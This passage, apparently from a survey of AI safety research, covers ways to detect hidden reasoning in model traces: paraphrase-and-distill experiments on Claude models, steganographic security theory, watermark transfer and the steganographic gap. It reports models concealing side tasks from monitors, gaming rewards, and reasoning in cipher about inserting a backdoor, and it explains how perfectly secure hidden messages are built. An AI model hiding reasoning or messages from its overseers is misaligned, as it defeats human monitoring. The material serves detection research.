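Researchers can also use paraphrasing to test whether a teacher's traces contain encoded reasoning. In the paraphrase-and-distill test, they train one student on the original traces and another on paraphrased versions. If the exact wording carries steps that a model needs, the student trained on paraphrases should solve fewer problems. Researchers can run this test without guessing how the code works.

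### Roger's experiment

Roger, who proposed paraphrasing as a defence with Greenblatt in 2023, ran this test in 2025 on an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from the AI company Anthropic. He had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase 10,000 of the checkpoint's mathematical traces that had correct answers. He then fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the original traces and another on the paraphrases. The two copies were almost equally accurate on MATH, with one attempt per problem at temperature 1.

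Roger prompted the paraphraser to standardise the text, so that its wording would depend less on the teacher's. He also prompted it to use common English and LaTeX formatting, because an unusual style might be harder for a base model to imitate. He removed both the original and the paraphrase when their lengths differed by at least 25% of the original's, which happened with about 10% of traces.

The paraphraser changed the meaning of some traces as well as their style. In one published example, the teacher correctly works out that the cosecant of 330° is −2, writes "Actually, hang on" and checks the calculation again. The paraphrase replaces this hesitation with "This is wrong", although the result is right. In another example, a student trained on paraphrases writes the same phrase after correct steps. The student had learned this error from the paraphraser, and the student's overall accuracy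 did not reveal it.

Roger also tried other changes to the training text:

| Training text | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Traces paraphrased whole | Very close to that with original traces |
| Traces paraphrased in chunks | Slightly lower |
| Traces with 5% of words deleted | Slightly lower |
| Traces with 20% of words deleted | Much lower |
| Counting from 1 to 3,000 instead of a trace | Poor |
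| No trace | Poor |

Counting gives the network thousands of extra tokens for silent computation, but it worked no better than answering immediately. The model therefore needed the trace's content, not just its length.

Deleting words from a trace is a crude way to break a fragile code. Roger tried it on only one base model, a weaker one, and found that it lowered performance about as much with paraphrased traces as with original ones. If the originals contained a fragile code, deleting words should have lowered performance more with them. But Roger considers the evidence ambiguous, since base models also struggle to imitate badly damaged text.

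The lower score for chunked paraphrases is also hard to interpret. Paraphrasing a trace in chunks may have removed more of any hidden code, but it also made the style less consistent, and Roger used a different prompt and no length filter for these paraphrases. Students built on four weaker base models scored much lower overall, again with little difference between original and paraphrased traces.

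### From a small gap to an upper bound

The two students could also have scored alike because the paraphraser left a code mostly intact. Roger therefore estimated how much encoded reasoning the result could have missed. Let $E$ be the accuracy that encoded reasoning adds, and let $b$ be the share of the links between wording and reasoning that paraphrasing breaks. If accuracy falls in proportion to the broken links, the observed gap $g$ between the students is

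$$g = bE, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = \frac{g}{b}.$$

From reading the paraphrases, Roger judged that they broke at least a fifth of the links. If so, encoded reasoning adds at most five times the observed gap. Roger put this upper limit at about 7 percentage points, which implies an observed gap of about 1.4 points. Having a trace at all added more than 50 points, so encoded reasoning would account for at most about a seventh of the benefit. Roger would be very concerned by a 5-point gap in a future model, because by the same calculation encoded reasoning could add up to 25 points.

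The figure of one fifth is a judgement, and it matters a lot. In the loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues, a mild paraphraser left a code based on capital letters fully readable. For such a code $b$ is zero, so no multiple of the gap gives an upper bound on what the code could contribute.

Sampling error also raises the bound. Roger's accuracy figures come from a sample of 1,500. If the students were about 80% accurate and their attempts were independent, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. The observed gap of 1.4 points would then be compatible with a true gap of about 4.3 points, which would raise the bound from 7 points to about 21.

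Accuracy may also not fall in proportion to the damage to a code. Suppose a model stores each bit once, and paraphrasing replaces a fifth of the bits with random ones. Half of the replacements will be right by chance, so 10% of the bits end up wrong. That is a fifth of the 50% error rate from guessing. If the model instead stores each bit three times and uses the majority value, only 2.8% end up wrong, about an eighteenth of the guessing rate. The correct multiplier for this code would be about 18 instead of 5.

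Roger also noted that reasoning may have diminishing returns, which complicates the argument. Suppose a trace adds 52 points and a few simple visible steps supply 45 of them. Encoded reasoning could supply the other 7, a small share of the total, even if it did most of the difficult reasoning. Roger is unsure how much this weakens the argument. The main worry is that a model could think about a subject without its trace giving any sign of it, and a small contribution to mathematics is weak evidence for or against that.

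### Anthropic's later tests

Anthropic has since used the test in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. All three published experiments compared students trained from the model's own base model.

| Model | Traces | Paraphraser | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MATH |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | AIME 2025 |
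| Claude Mythos Preview | 9,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Internal mathematics benchmark |

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic found very similar accuracy with original and paraphrased traces. It concluded that most of the information the model uses from its math traces is probably understandable to people. Paraphrases made with the new prompt contained large chunks of the original less often than Roger's did. This makes the new result somewhat stronger and shows that some wording in the first experiment had survived paraphrasing unchanged.

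AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, and each student answered each question 16 times. With 480 answers per student, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 6 points between two equally good students, so the test could have missed a gap large enough to worry Roger.

In April 2026, Anthropic again found very similar accuracy for the two students, this time for Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, puts the accuracy at about 86.4% for both.

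Anthropic took the traces in both tests from a checkpoint before the end of training because repeating the test on the final model would have been expensive. It expects the final models to give similar results, since most of the reinforcement learning was already complete and encoded reasoning would probably emerge gradually. But a late, sudden change is possible, as in the fine-tuning experiments by Schulz and colleagues, though reinforcement learning may behave differently from fine-tuning.

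Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, lists tests of how well a model can control its trace and hide a password, but no section on encoded content. It describes the reasoning of Mythos 5 as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Denser text makes a paraphrase-and-distill test more useful but harder to run, because the paraphraser has to understand the jargon to keep its meaning.

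### When equal scores hide a code

In a comparison of detection methods, Anwar and colleagues credit Roger's test with needing no sample of text known to be free of codes and with being able to detect even a perfectly secure code, one whose text has exactly the same statistics as ordinary writing. Inspecting the text could never expose such a code, but paraphrasing the text can destroy it and lower the student's accuracy. They object that the test cannot detect codes that survive paraphrasing. If both students score equally, there may have been no code, or both may have learned it.

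Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, built codes of this kind, in which the type of reasoning in each step of a trace, rather than its wording, carries hidden information. Across four model families and two kinds of reasoning task, these codes survived strong paraphrasing more reliably than keyword-based codes and did not make the traces less useful for reasoning. A paraphraser that accounted for reasoning strategies removed much of the hidden information. A developer could add such a paraphraser as a third condition in the test, although changing a solution's strategy makes mistakes more likely.

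A wording-based code can also survive if the paraphraser translates it consistently. Suppose a teacher writes an equation after every numbered list and a sentence after every bulleted one, and the paraphraser swaps the two kinds of list. The student can learn the swapped rule just as easily. In a discussion of the experiment, one critic argued that consistent translation is more likely when a model paraphrases a whole trace at once than when it paraphrases in chunks. Roger replied that the paraphraser had visibly standardised much of the text and that sampling at temperature 1 added random variation, either of which would break such a rule. But he agreed that it is unclear how closely real paraphrasing resembles a consistent translation.

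Another critic worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might share a code with its successor and preserve it when paraphrasing. Roger thought this very unlikely but wanted to see results with other paraphrasers. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had mostly refused to paraphrase such long texts. Anthropic's later tests also used a paraphraser from the Claude family, so none of the three experiments fully rules out a shared code.

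The student trained on the original traces may also fail to learn the code, in which case both students will score the same even though the teacher relies on it. This is a serious possibility with about 10,000 traces, because the models that Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned needed at least 14,400 examples to learn hidden reasoning in ordinary answers. A base model might learn its own descendant's code faster. A developer could check by comparing the student trained on the original traces with the teacher. If the student does nearly as well, it has probably learned whatever the teacher needs, but if it does much worse, an unlearned code is only one possible reason.

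The test could also miss encoded reasoning that helped only during the teacher's training. Roger points out that a model might use a code to discover good methods during reinforcement learning, then write those methods out in plain words. A student could learn them from the paraphrases without the code. Roger would be surprised, though, if a code were useful enough to guide learning but unnecessary afterwards.

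The choice of problems also limits the result. Roger gave the model plenty of room to think, so it had little reason to compress its reasoning. He thinks the result mostly rules out the idea that English is so inefficient that models hide a lot of reasoning even under mild length limits. Traces written under a tight limit might differ. For both later models, Anthropic used mathematical traces without tool calls, so its results do not cover traces from AI agents, where reasoning may be easier to hide.

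### When unequal scores do not reveal a code

The student trained on paraphrased traces may score lower just because the paraphraser damaged the ordinary argument, as the aggressive paraphraser did with some of the loan summaries. An unfamiliar style could also lower the score, even if no content is lost, because the base model would have to learn the style as well as the mathematics.

The two kinds of error skew the result in opposite directions. Light paraphrasing keeps the argument but may also keep the hidden code, while heavy paraphrasing is more likely to break both. Without further evidence, a developer who sees a 5-point gap cannot tell how much of it came from encoded reasoning.

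Extra controls can separate some of these causes. A developer could ask an independent model to solve the problems from the paraphrased traces and from the originals. If that model also does worse with the paraphrases, the paraphrasing probably removed ordinary content. The developer could also plant a known code in some of the original traces and check whether its removal shows up in the students' scores. This would replace Roger's estimate of one fifth with a measurement for that code, though the result might differ for a code that arose in training.

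Roger and Greenblatt had suggested paraphrasing the trace while the model is still writing it, as a defence. Using this as a test would avoid the question of whether a student had learned the code. If accuracy held up, whatever the model relied on would have to survive paraphrasing. Roger tried this briefly, but the procedure seemed to distract the model. Asking it to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered accuracy on MATH by 7%.

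Roger suggested first fine-tuning the model on traces divided into marked blocks, to get it used to the format, then paraphrasing each block as the model writes it. The model would still not be used to seeing its own reasoning reworded. Training it on paraphrased blocks would solve that problem, but could also teach it a code that survives paraphrasing.

### Inherited traits and unspoken plans

Even a perfect version of the test would detect only hidden content that helps with the task being scored. A teacher could leave its successor a message unrelated to mathematics, and removing it would not lower the successor's score on a mathematics test. Nor would removing a statistical signature that passes on a preference for owls. Equal accuracy is therefore not evidence that a student hasn't inherited its teacher's traits.

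A model can also pass the test and still leave important things out of its traces. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 harmful side tasks to complete in secret while a weaker model monitored it. Opus 4.6 referred to the side task in its reasoning in 26% of cases, down from 74% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic describes this as a real improvement in stealth, although Opus 4.6 evaded the monitor only 18% of the time. Anthropic also warns that although Mythos Preview probably doesn't encode its reasoning, it may not always write down what a monitor would need to know.

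Training on earlier models' traces may have contributed to this silence. Opus 4.6 first learned to reason from transcripts of earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5. Some of the training used for still earlier models could have penalised unwanted content in their reasoning. Anthropic did not use that training for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, but suggests that the inherited transcripts may help explain why the models do not reliably mention side tasks. Another possible cause is that the models sometimes put reasoning in their visible answers instead. If the transcripts are responsible, a successor has learned from them to leave side tasks unmentioned, and paraphrasing the transcripts would neither remove nor expose that habit.

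### Testing for the skill itself

Shiromani and colleagues, in *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (December 2026), propose testing whether a model is capable of hidden reasoning at all. The method relies on transfer learning, in which training on one task affects how a model learns another. Their work shares a code collection with that of Schulz and colleagues.

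Such effects could be informative because a model that can already reason in one hidden code should need less training to use another. It would have to learn new symbols, but it would already have the harder skill of computing hidden steps while writing a sensible answer. Schulz and colleagues found that their models learned hidden reasoning much more slowly than messaging, which suggests comparing the two speeds within one model. A model that learned both at nearly the same speed would be a candidate for closer study. Making the comparison within one model also helps account for some models learning everything faster.

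This kind of test would not require finding or removing the model's existing code, so it could reveal a skill that paraphrasing misses. But a model may have the skill and never use it, or may learn a new code quickly because it is good at following unfamiliar formats. The paraphrase-and-distill test instead examines traces the model actually wrote. A developer who found signs of the skill would have more reason to distrust equal scores on that test and to repeat it with a different paraphraser and with agents' records.

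## What inspection of the text alone can establish

Inspecting a set of traces costs much less than training two students to test it. Inspection by a person, a model or a statistical test can find wrong steps, undisguised ciphers and any code whose rule the inspector knows, but it cannot guarantee that a trace carries only its surface meaning.

Suppose that "so" and "hence" are equally likely at 100 places in a trace, and that the teacher has 100 bits to send. The teacher and the intended reader share a secret key, a list of 100 random bits. At each place, the teacher writes "so" if the message bit matches the key bit and "hence" if it doesn't. Because the key is random, the two words remain equally likely at each place, as in a trace with no message. For every possible 100-bit message, some key would decode this trace to that message. Without the key, the text therefore gives no evidence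 of what the message is, or that there is one.

### Cachin's definition

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, starts from an older puzzle in which two prisoners plan an escape through letters that a warden reads. The warden has to decide whether each letter is ordinary or contains a hidden message. Let $P_C(z)$ be the probability of text $z$ when the sender has nothing to hide, and $P_S(z)$ its probability when the sender is hiding a message. Cachin measures security by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two,

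$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_z P_C(z) \log \frac{P_C(z)}{P_S(z)}.$$

A method is perfectly secure if this divergence is zero, meaning the two distributions are identical. The warden then can't detect a hidden message by reading the letter any better than by guessing.

A small divergence also limits what the warden can detect. If the divergence is $\epsilon$ (using natural logarithms) and the warden never accuses an innocent prisoner, the chance of missing a real message is at least $e^{-\epsilon}$. No calculation on the text can increase the divergence, so a word count or a judge model's score gives the warden no more evidence than the traces themselves.

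The definition is useful only if it rests on an accurate account of what innocent text looks like. Cachin points out that an encrypted message is perfectly hidden among random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

### Perfect security with a language model

A language model can generate realistic innocent text and give the exact probability of every token. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) showed how to hide a message in such text with zero divergence. The sender combines the message with the key to make it look like random bits, then uses those bits to choose the tokens.

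The difficulty is that real word choices are rarely even. Suppose the model would write "so" 60% of the time and "hence" 40% of the time. The sender needs a joint distribution of bits and words that keeps both sets of probabilities unchanged, which mathematicians call a coupling. Here is one:

| | "so" | "hence" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bit 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

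To encode a 0, the sender always writes "so". To encode a 1, the sender writes "hence" 80% of the time and "so" otherwise. The words appear in their usual proportions, so the warden sees nothing unusual. A reader who sees "hence" knows the bit is 1, and a reader who sees "so" knows it is 0 with probability 5/6. Later words can resolve the remaining doubt.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. Choosing the word independently of the bit is also a coupling, but it conveys no information about the bit. The most efficient coupling has the lowest joint entropy, so the word conveys as much about the bit as the probabilities allow. The coupling in the table conveys about 0.61 bits per choice, out of a maximum of 0.97.

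For each token, their algorithm picks the block of message bits about which the reader is still most uncertain, couples it with the model's next-token probabilities, draws a token and updates the reader's beliefs. The reader runs the same updates with the same model. In tests with GPT-2, the measured divergence was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while three earlier methods had divergences many orders of magnitude larger. Fewer than one bit in a million was decoded incorrectly. But *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes some bit errors, and that the method needs so much computation that it is hard to use with a full vocabulary. The GPT-2 tests drew only from the more likely tokens.

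The method assumes that the sender knows the exact distribution of innocent text. A person imitating ordinary letters could not meet this condition, but a model can, because its own probabilities define what it would normally write. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) relaxes the condition for a sender who can only collect samples of innocent text, if each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones and the sender knows that limit. This helps little with a reasoning trace, where a word can depend on something thousands of tokens earlier.

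Other requirements make the method an unlikely way for a teacher to send messages to its successor. To decode a message, the successor would need the key and the teacher's probabilities, but it has different weights and may never receive the teacher's full prompt. The text must also arrive unaltered, so paraphrasing would probably destroy the message. Finally, the sender has to control the random draw, which the sampling software normally makes. Whoever runs that software could use the method directly, but a model would have to imitate it by shifting its own probabilities according to a key it had somehow learned.

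### Detecting a trait across a whole dataset

A statistical signature is not perfectly secure, so evidence of it accumulates over many traces. Suppose a clean teacher and a teacher with some trait answer the same kinds of prompts, and their traces differ by a divergence of $D$ per trace. Cachin applies a standard result called Stein's lemma. For $n$ independent traces and a fixed rate of false alarms, the best possible test misses the trait with a probability that falls roughly as

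$$\beta_n \approx e^{-nD}.$$

Take $D = 0.001$ nats, where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This number is only an illustration, not a measurement. A divergence of that size would arise if, at one place in each trace, the clean teacher wrote "hence" 50% of the time and the other teacher wrote it 52.2% of the time. From a single trace, no test could tell the two teachers apart more than about 51% of the time. Setting $e^{-0.001n}$ equal to 0.01 gives

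$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{0.001} \approx 4{,}600.$$

This estimate is optimistic because the formula leaves out the extra traces needed to keep false alarms rare. Under a normal approximation, a test on 4,600 traces that raises a false alarm 5% of the time would miss the trait about 8% of the time. Keeping both error rates to 1% would take about 10,800 traces. DeepSeek-R1's 600,000 reasoning examples would still be more than enough, and would allow the same accuracy for a divergence about 55 times smaller.

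### The missing reference

The best test sums $\log(P_C/P_S)$ over all the traces, so the auditor needs to know how probable each trace would be under a clean teacher. Researchers who plant a trait can compute this with the model they kept from before planting it, but a developer with a production teacher has no comparable model. If a trusted clean version of the teacher existed and reasoned equally well, the developer could train on its traces instead.

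Anwar and colleagues describe the problem as circular. To define a distribution of innocent traces, an auditor must already know which traces are innocent, but the test is meant to determine this. The auditor also cannot use a definition from elsewhere, because normal reasoning varies so much between models and training methods.

The obvious substitutes all differ from the teacher for harmless reasons. Human solutions are shorter and more polished. The teacher's base model has not learned to reason at length. An earlier checkpoint is closer, but further training changes much more than any one trait, and the checkpoint may already have the trait. Another company's model has its own recognisable vocabulary. If two ordinary models differ by 1 nat per trace (again an illustration), five traces bring $e^{-nD}$ below 1%. This would only confirm that the traces came from different models. The auditor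 could not pick out the trait's 0.001 nats from that difference without already knowing what to look for.

Without a reference, auditors judge a text by whether it seems strange, as model judges do in practice. This can mislead them, because the odd words in o3's traces may be harmless and a perfectly hidden message doesn't look strange at all. When $D$ is zero, $e^{-nD}$ stays at 1 however many traces the auditor collects.

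### What the holder of a key can prove

The missing-reference problem does not apply to watermarks. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether a company can tell that someone has trained a model on its watermarked text. They call text radioactive if it leaves a detectable trace in a model trained on it.

The main watermark uses the two preceding tokens and a secret key to select a quarter of the vocabulary as a "green list". The software raises the scores of the green tokens before it draws the next token. Different preceding pairs give different green lists, so no word is favoured overall.

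To test a student, the key holder feeds it watermarked text and checks how often its most likely next token is green. A model that never trained on the watermark should choose a green token 25% of the time, whatever its style or other training, so the key holder needs no other reference for comparison. The researchers scored 225,000 predictions. With that many, a rate of about 25.4% or higher would have only a 1 in 100,000 probability of occurring by chance.

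The teacher was Llama-2-chat-7B, and the student was Llama-1-7B, trained on 100,000 instructions with answers. The table shows what share of the training data was watermarked when the test reached a p-value below 1 in 100,000.

| What the key holder has | Exact training texts known | Training texts unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The student's weights | 1% | 5% |
| Only the student's answers | 1% | 10% |

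A student can copy green tokens from the text in its context, and when the researchers counted these repeats, the test gave strong false positives for models that had never trained on watermarked text. The signal in the student's answers was very strong when one preceding token selected the green list, but barely detectable when four did. A second round of training on human text weakened the signal without erasing it.

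Later work extended this to reasoning traces. *TextSeal* tested three watermarks using 5,000 mathematics problems and kept only traces that had a correct answer and no long repetitions. These ordinary quality filters did not remove the watermarks, and all three passed from a 14-billion-parameter teacher to a 3-billion-parameter student. For the TextSeal watermark, about 2,350 traces were enough to reduce the probability that the detected pattern arose by chance to around $10^{-110}$.

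These watermarks replace the software's random draw with one computed from the key and the preceding tokens. They are called "distortion-free" because each token keeps its normal probability when averaged over all possible keys. But the company uses the same keys for every response, so the same few words tend to be followed by the same continuation, and the student learns that preference. An inspector without the key could look for unusually consistent choices after repeated phrases. But the inspector would need to know how consistent the unmarked teacher is to judge what is unusual, and the text alone does not provide that reference.

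A key holder who sees only the student's answers has a harder task. *Watermark Basins* reports tests on 1,200 students of one reasoning model, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The earlier kind of test caught 29% of the students when one preceding token determined the watermark and 1.3% when three did. A new test caught 79% and 45%, respectively. It converts the student's answers into gradients on a small reference model and subtracts the directions that unmarked models share. It then compares what is left with the effects of the real key and 999 decoy keys. The probability that the real key would match better than every decoy by chance is 1 in 1,000. Compression and reinforcement learning did not defeat the test, but further training on clean data could weaken it.

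Such patterns are now common in text that other developers may collect. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic explains how Claude's new text watermark works, flags its limitations*, the watermark uses a secret key to guide Claude's choice among equally natural wordings and adds no hidden characters or metadata. Anthropic introduced the watermark with models released from August 2026.

Radioactivity is the clearest evidence that normal-looking traces can carry a pattern that inspectors miss and successors learn. The known patterns are harmless marks added by people who control the sampling software. The key can prove only that the student trained on text marked with it, and gives no information about other patterns in the same text. Sander and colleagues found that when text is unmarked, it is difficult to show even that a student trained on it, unless the tester has both the student's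 weights and the exact training texts.

### Three claims an auditor might make

An auditor who reports that a set of traces is "clean" could mean several different things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | What the auditor needs | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| No known code is present | A decoder for every code on a list | The traces contain a code that is not on the list |
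| No code that a given reader can use is present | The reader, and a task that hidden content would help with | Another reader can use the content, or it helps with another task |
| No effect on a student will follow | A student trained on the traces, and a suitable comparison | A different student, training method or amount of data gives a different result |

The text alone can support only the claim about known codes, and the auditor has to allow for the number of codes tested. Testing for 1,000 codes with a 1% false-alarm rate for each would produce about ten false alarms on clean traces, so each test needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 to keep the overall rate near 1%. A shared list of codes would be most useful for those that researchers have already seen models learn, such as the substitutes for penalised words.

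To test the claim about a given reader, the auditor has to observe what that reader does with the text. Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap is based on this idea. This approach can work even for a perfectly secure code, because the evidence comes from the reader's better performance. It would miss a message that takes effect only later, under conditions the auditor didn't test.

Neither kind of evidence supports the claim about students. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the number-sequence experiment with a Qwen teacher fine-tuned to prefer owls. The numbers contained no code for an auditor to find, yet the teacher's students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers to questions about choosing an animal, compared with none of 300 answers from the original model.

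The text alone does not determine the outcome of training. The outcome also depends on which tokens the developer trains on, as in Long and Paulo's masking experiment, and on how closely the student model is related to the teacher.

If a teacher's traces had exactly the same distribution as a clean teacher's, a student would be no more likely to acquire the trait from one than from the other. This is because a training run with a fixed random seed is a function of the dataset, so it cannot increase the divergence between two possible sources of that dataset. Any trait a student acquires from its teacher's traces must therefore correspond to some statistical difference between those traces and a clean teacher's. But an auditor would need the clean teacher to measure that difference or show that there is none.

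## Comparing readers who can and cannot use the hidden content

People cannot rule out a hidden message by reading a text, but a useful one should change the behavior of a model that can decode it. Anwar and colleagues therefore give the same text to two models, only one of which can decode hidden messages, and compare how much the text helps each with a task. Their measure, the steganographic gap, does not require a sample of text known to be free of hidden messages.

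### Usable information

The measure builds on the idea of usable information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). In ordinary information theory, a letter in a breakable cipher contains as much information as the original. But it contains no usable information for a reader who cannot break the cipher. Decrypting the letter creates usable information for that reader without adding to the letter's content.

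Xu and colleagues scored readers on the probabilities they gave to the possible answers. Anwar and colleagues allow any score, such as the share of questions a model gets right. Let $X$ be a question and $Z$ a text that might help with it. Let $U(X)$ be the best score a reader can expect from the question alone, and $U(X, Z)$ the best it can expect with the text as well. The usable information in the text is the gain

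$$I(Z) = U(X, Z) - U(X).$$

If a model answers 50% of questions correctly without a trace and 90% with it, the gain is 0.40. In theory the gain is never negative, because a reader can ignore the trace. Real models sometimes do worse with a confusing trace, so Anwar and colleagues use the higher of the two scores.

### The gap and its normalised form

The intended reader knows the code. The trusted reader, which Anwar and colleagues call the Sentinel, should be equally capable but does not know the code. The steganographic gap is the difference between their gains:

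$$\Delta = I_{\text{intended}} - I_{\text{trusted}}.$$

Dividing by the intended reader's gain gives the normalised gap,

$$\tilde{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{trusted}}}{I_{\text{intended}}}.$$

This is the share of the text's value that the trusted reader misses. It is 0 when both readers gain equally and 1 when only the intended reader gains anything. It is negative when the trusted reader gains more.

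The model that writes a reasoning trace is usually also its intended reader, because it uses the trace to reach its answer. Anwar and colleagues save the trace, show it to both models and ask each for an immediate answer, so that neither can solve the problem by writing out its own reasoning.

The gap depends on how useful the hidden content is for the task. One bit can produce a large gap if it settles a decision, while even a long message produces none if it is unrelated to the task. Concealing the message well does not reduce the gap either. Suppose the task is to say whether a text contains a message, and guessing is right 50% of the time. If the intended reader is always right and the best statistical test is right 51% of the time, the reader's gain over guessing is 0.50, the test's is 0.01, and the normalised gap is 0.98.

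### Code words for coin flips

Anwar and colleagues trained three small Qwen models to track a coin through a series of flips. One model wrote "Heads" and "Tails", and another wrote "Sun" and "Moon". The third used four code words, "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. They then gave each model's traces to that model and the other two.

| Writer and intended reader | Trusted reader | Intended reader's gain | Trusted reader's gain | Normalised gap |
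|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four code words | Plain words | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Two code words | Plain words | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Two code words | Four code words | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

The four-word model's traces gave a benefit of 0.52 when the four-word model read them and 0.37 when the two-word model did, a gap of $0.52 - 0.37 = 0.15$. The two-word model's benefit was therefore 29% smaller ($0.15 / 0.52 \approx 0.29$).

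That model had two unfamiliar words to interpret, "East" and "West". The plain-word model also had two, "Sun" and "Moon", but it missed 70% of the value. A model that can already interpret "Sun" can probably infer the meaning of "East" from the surrounding steps. Counting unfamiliar words would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring the gap.

A text can look suspicious and still have a positive gap. Schulz and colleagues would class these code words as an open cipher. The gap shrank when the researchers made the trusted readers reason for longer before answering, because the readers could then often work out the code words.

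The gap can also serve as a training target. The researchers rewarded a paraphraser for closing the gap on four-word traces and penalised it when the intended reader's accuracy fell. It learned to translate the code words back into "Heads" and "Tails". The trusted reader's gain rose from 0.04 to 0.48, and the normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. Such a paraphraser leaves the hidden content in the trace but makes it readable, so a developer could filter it.

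### Six codes in loan summaries

The same paper measures the gap for the six codes from its paraphrasing tests. The intended reader was the fine-tuned model from those tests, which always made the correct decision on the original summaries. The trusted reader was a model the researchers trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries. It was right on 68% of new ordinary summaries, close to the limit of about 70% for anyone who has only the financial details. Knowing the code should therefore raise accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

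| Channel | Code | Trusted reader correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Case of headings | 48% | 52 |
| Structural | Numbered or dashed list | 66% | 34 |
| Syntactic | "employment" or "job" | 73% | 28 |
| Syntactic | Active or passive voice | 74% | 27 |
| Semantic | Neutral tone, or sceptical with invented gaps | 52% | 48 |
| Semantic | Education and occupation judged well or badly | 72% | 28 |

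These gaps are raw differences in accuracy. They equal the differences in gain if both readers would be equally accurate without a summary. The gap was positive for all six codes, including the two semantic codes that paraphrasing left almost intact.

Two of the gaps are much larger than 30 points. The gap for the code in the headings was large mainly because the coded summaries were long and cautious, while the trusted reader had trained on short bullet lists. It tended to accept everyone when given summaries in this unfamiliar style. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, and the gap narrowed to about 35 points.

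Rewriting did not help with the sceptical summaries. They included concerns about credit history, collateral and savings, none of which appeared in the applications. The intended reader was able to ignore these invented concerns, but they misled the trusted reader. Anwar and colleagues therefore consider this larger gap genuine.

Measuring the gap again after paraphrasing can show whether the paraphraser removed a code. Damage to a summary's ordinary content should lower both readers' accuracy, so it affects the gap less than it affects the intended reader's accuracy. After aggressive paraphrasing, the gap for the headings fell from 52 points to 13, but the gap for judgements of education and occupation stayed at about 30. The paraphrasing tended to swap "employment" and "job", and the gap for that pair fell to −32, so a negative gap does not prove that the signal is gone.

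### Codes that anyone can read

The loan task comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to stop models from gaming their rewards over several steps. In one experiment, a model learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. The tone influenced a separate decision model whose weights never changed, so the code worked without training the reader.

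Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write warm summaries of loan applicants of one nationality and cold summaries of applicants of the other. With the summaries, both this model and the original Qwen model predicted the loan decision correctly 88% of the time. The original model gained about twice as much from the summaries as the trained model did, which gives a normalised gap of −1. Neither model could identify the applicant's nationality better than chance.

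Any capable model can use the tone, so the trusted reader benefits as much as the intended one and the gap is zero. Under this definition, the summaries contain no steganography. But they are still biased by nationality, and a successor trained on them could learn the bias.

The code based on education and occupation also relied on favourable and unfavourable judgements, yet its gap was 28 points. The difference may come from how the researchers prepared the trusted reader. In the six-code test, the reader had been trained on ordinary summaries, where tone predicted the decision poorly. In the later test, the reader was an untrained model that could treat a warm summary as a reason to approve the loan. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about similar codes by preparing the trusted reader differently.

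A public code may also become private with more training. Anwar and colleagues report that the model in the *MONA* experiments first used a code based on tone and later switched to one that the original model could not use. In their own experiments, training became unstable before it reached that stage.

### Choosing the trusted reader and the task

If the trusted reader is too weak, a gap can appear even when the text contains no code. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a text that is just a noisy measurement of the right answer, 0 or 1. A reader that answers 1 whenever the measurement exceeds one half is right 69% of the time, which is 19 percentage points better than a weaker reader that always answers 1 and is right half the time.

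Using a weak model as the trusted reader can also mask a real code. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote plain solutions to school mathematics problems. Reading them raised a three-billion-parameter model's score by 78 points and the larger model's by 59, because the smaller model could solve fewer of the problems alone and had more to gain. The researchers then enciphered a quarter of the words with a simple letter cipher, but only in the trusted reader's copy. The gap, meaning the larger model's gain minus the trusted reader's, was still slightly negative when the smaller model was the trusted reader. It was about 5 points when the trusted reader was as capable as the writer.

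Some models may decline to read suspicious text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a letter-pair cipher about a backdoor it was inserting into a program. They asked the readers to find the secret input that triggered the backdoor.

| Fine-tuning examples | Intended reader's gain | GPT-5's gain | Gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 87 points | 30 points | 56 points | 0.65 |
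| 6,000 | 24 points | 0 points | 24 points | 1.00 |

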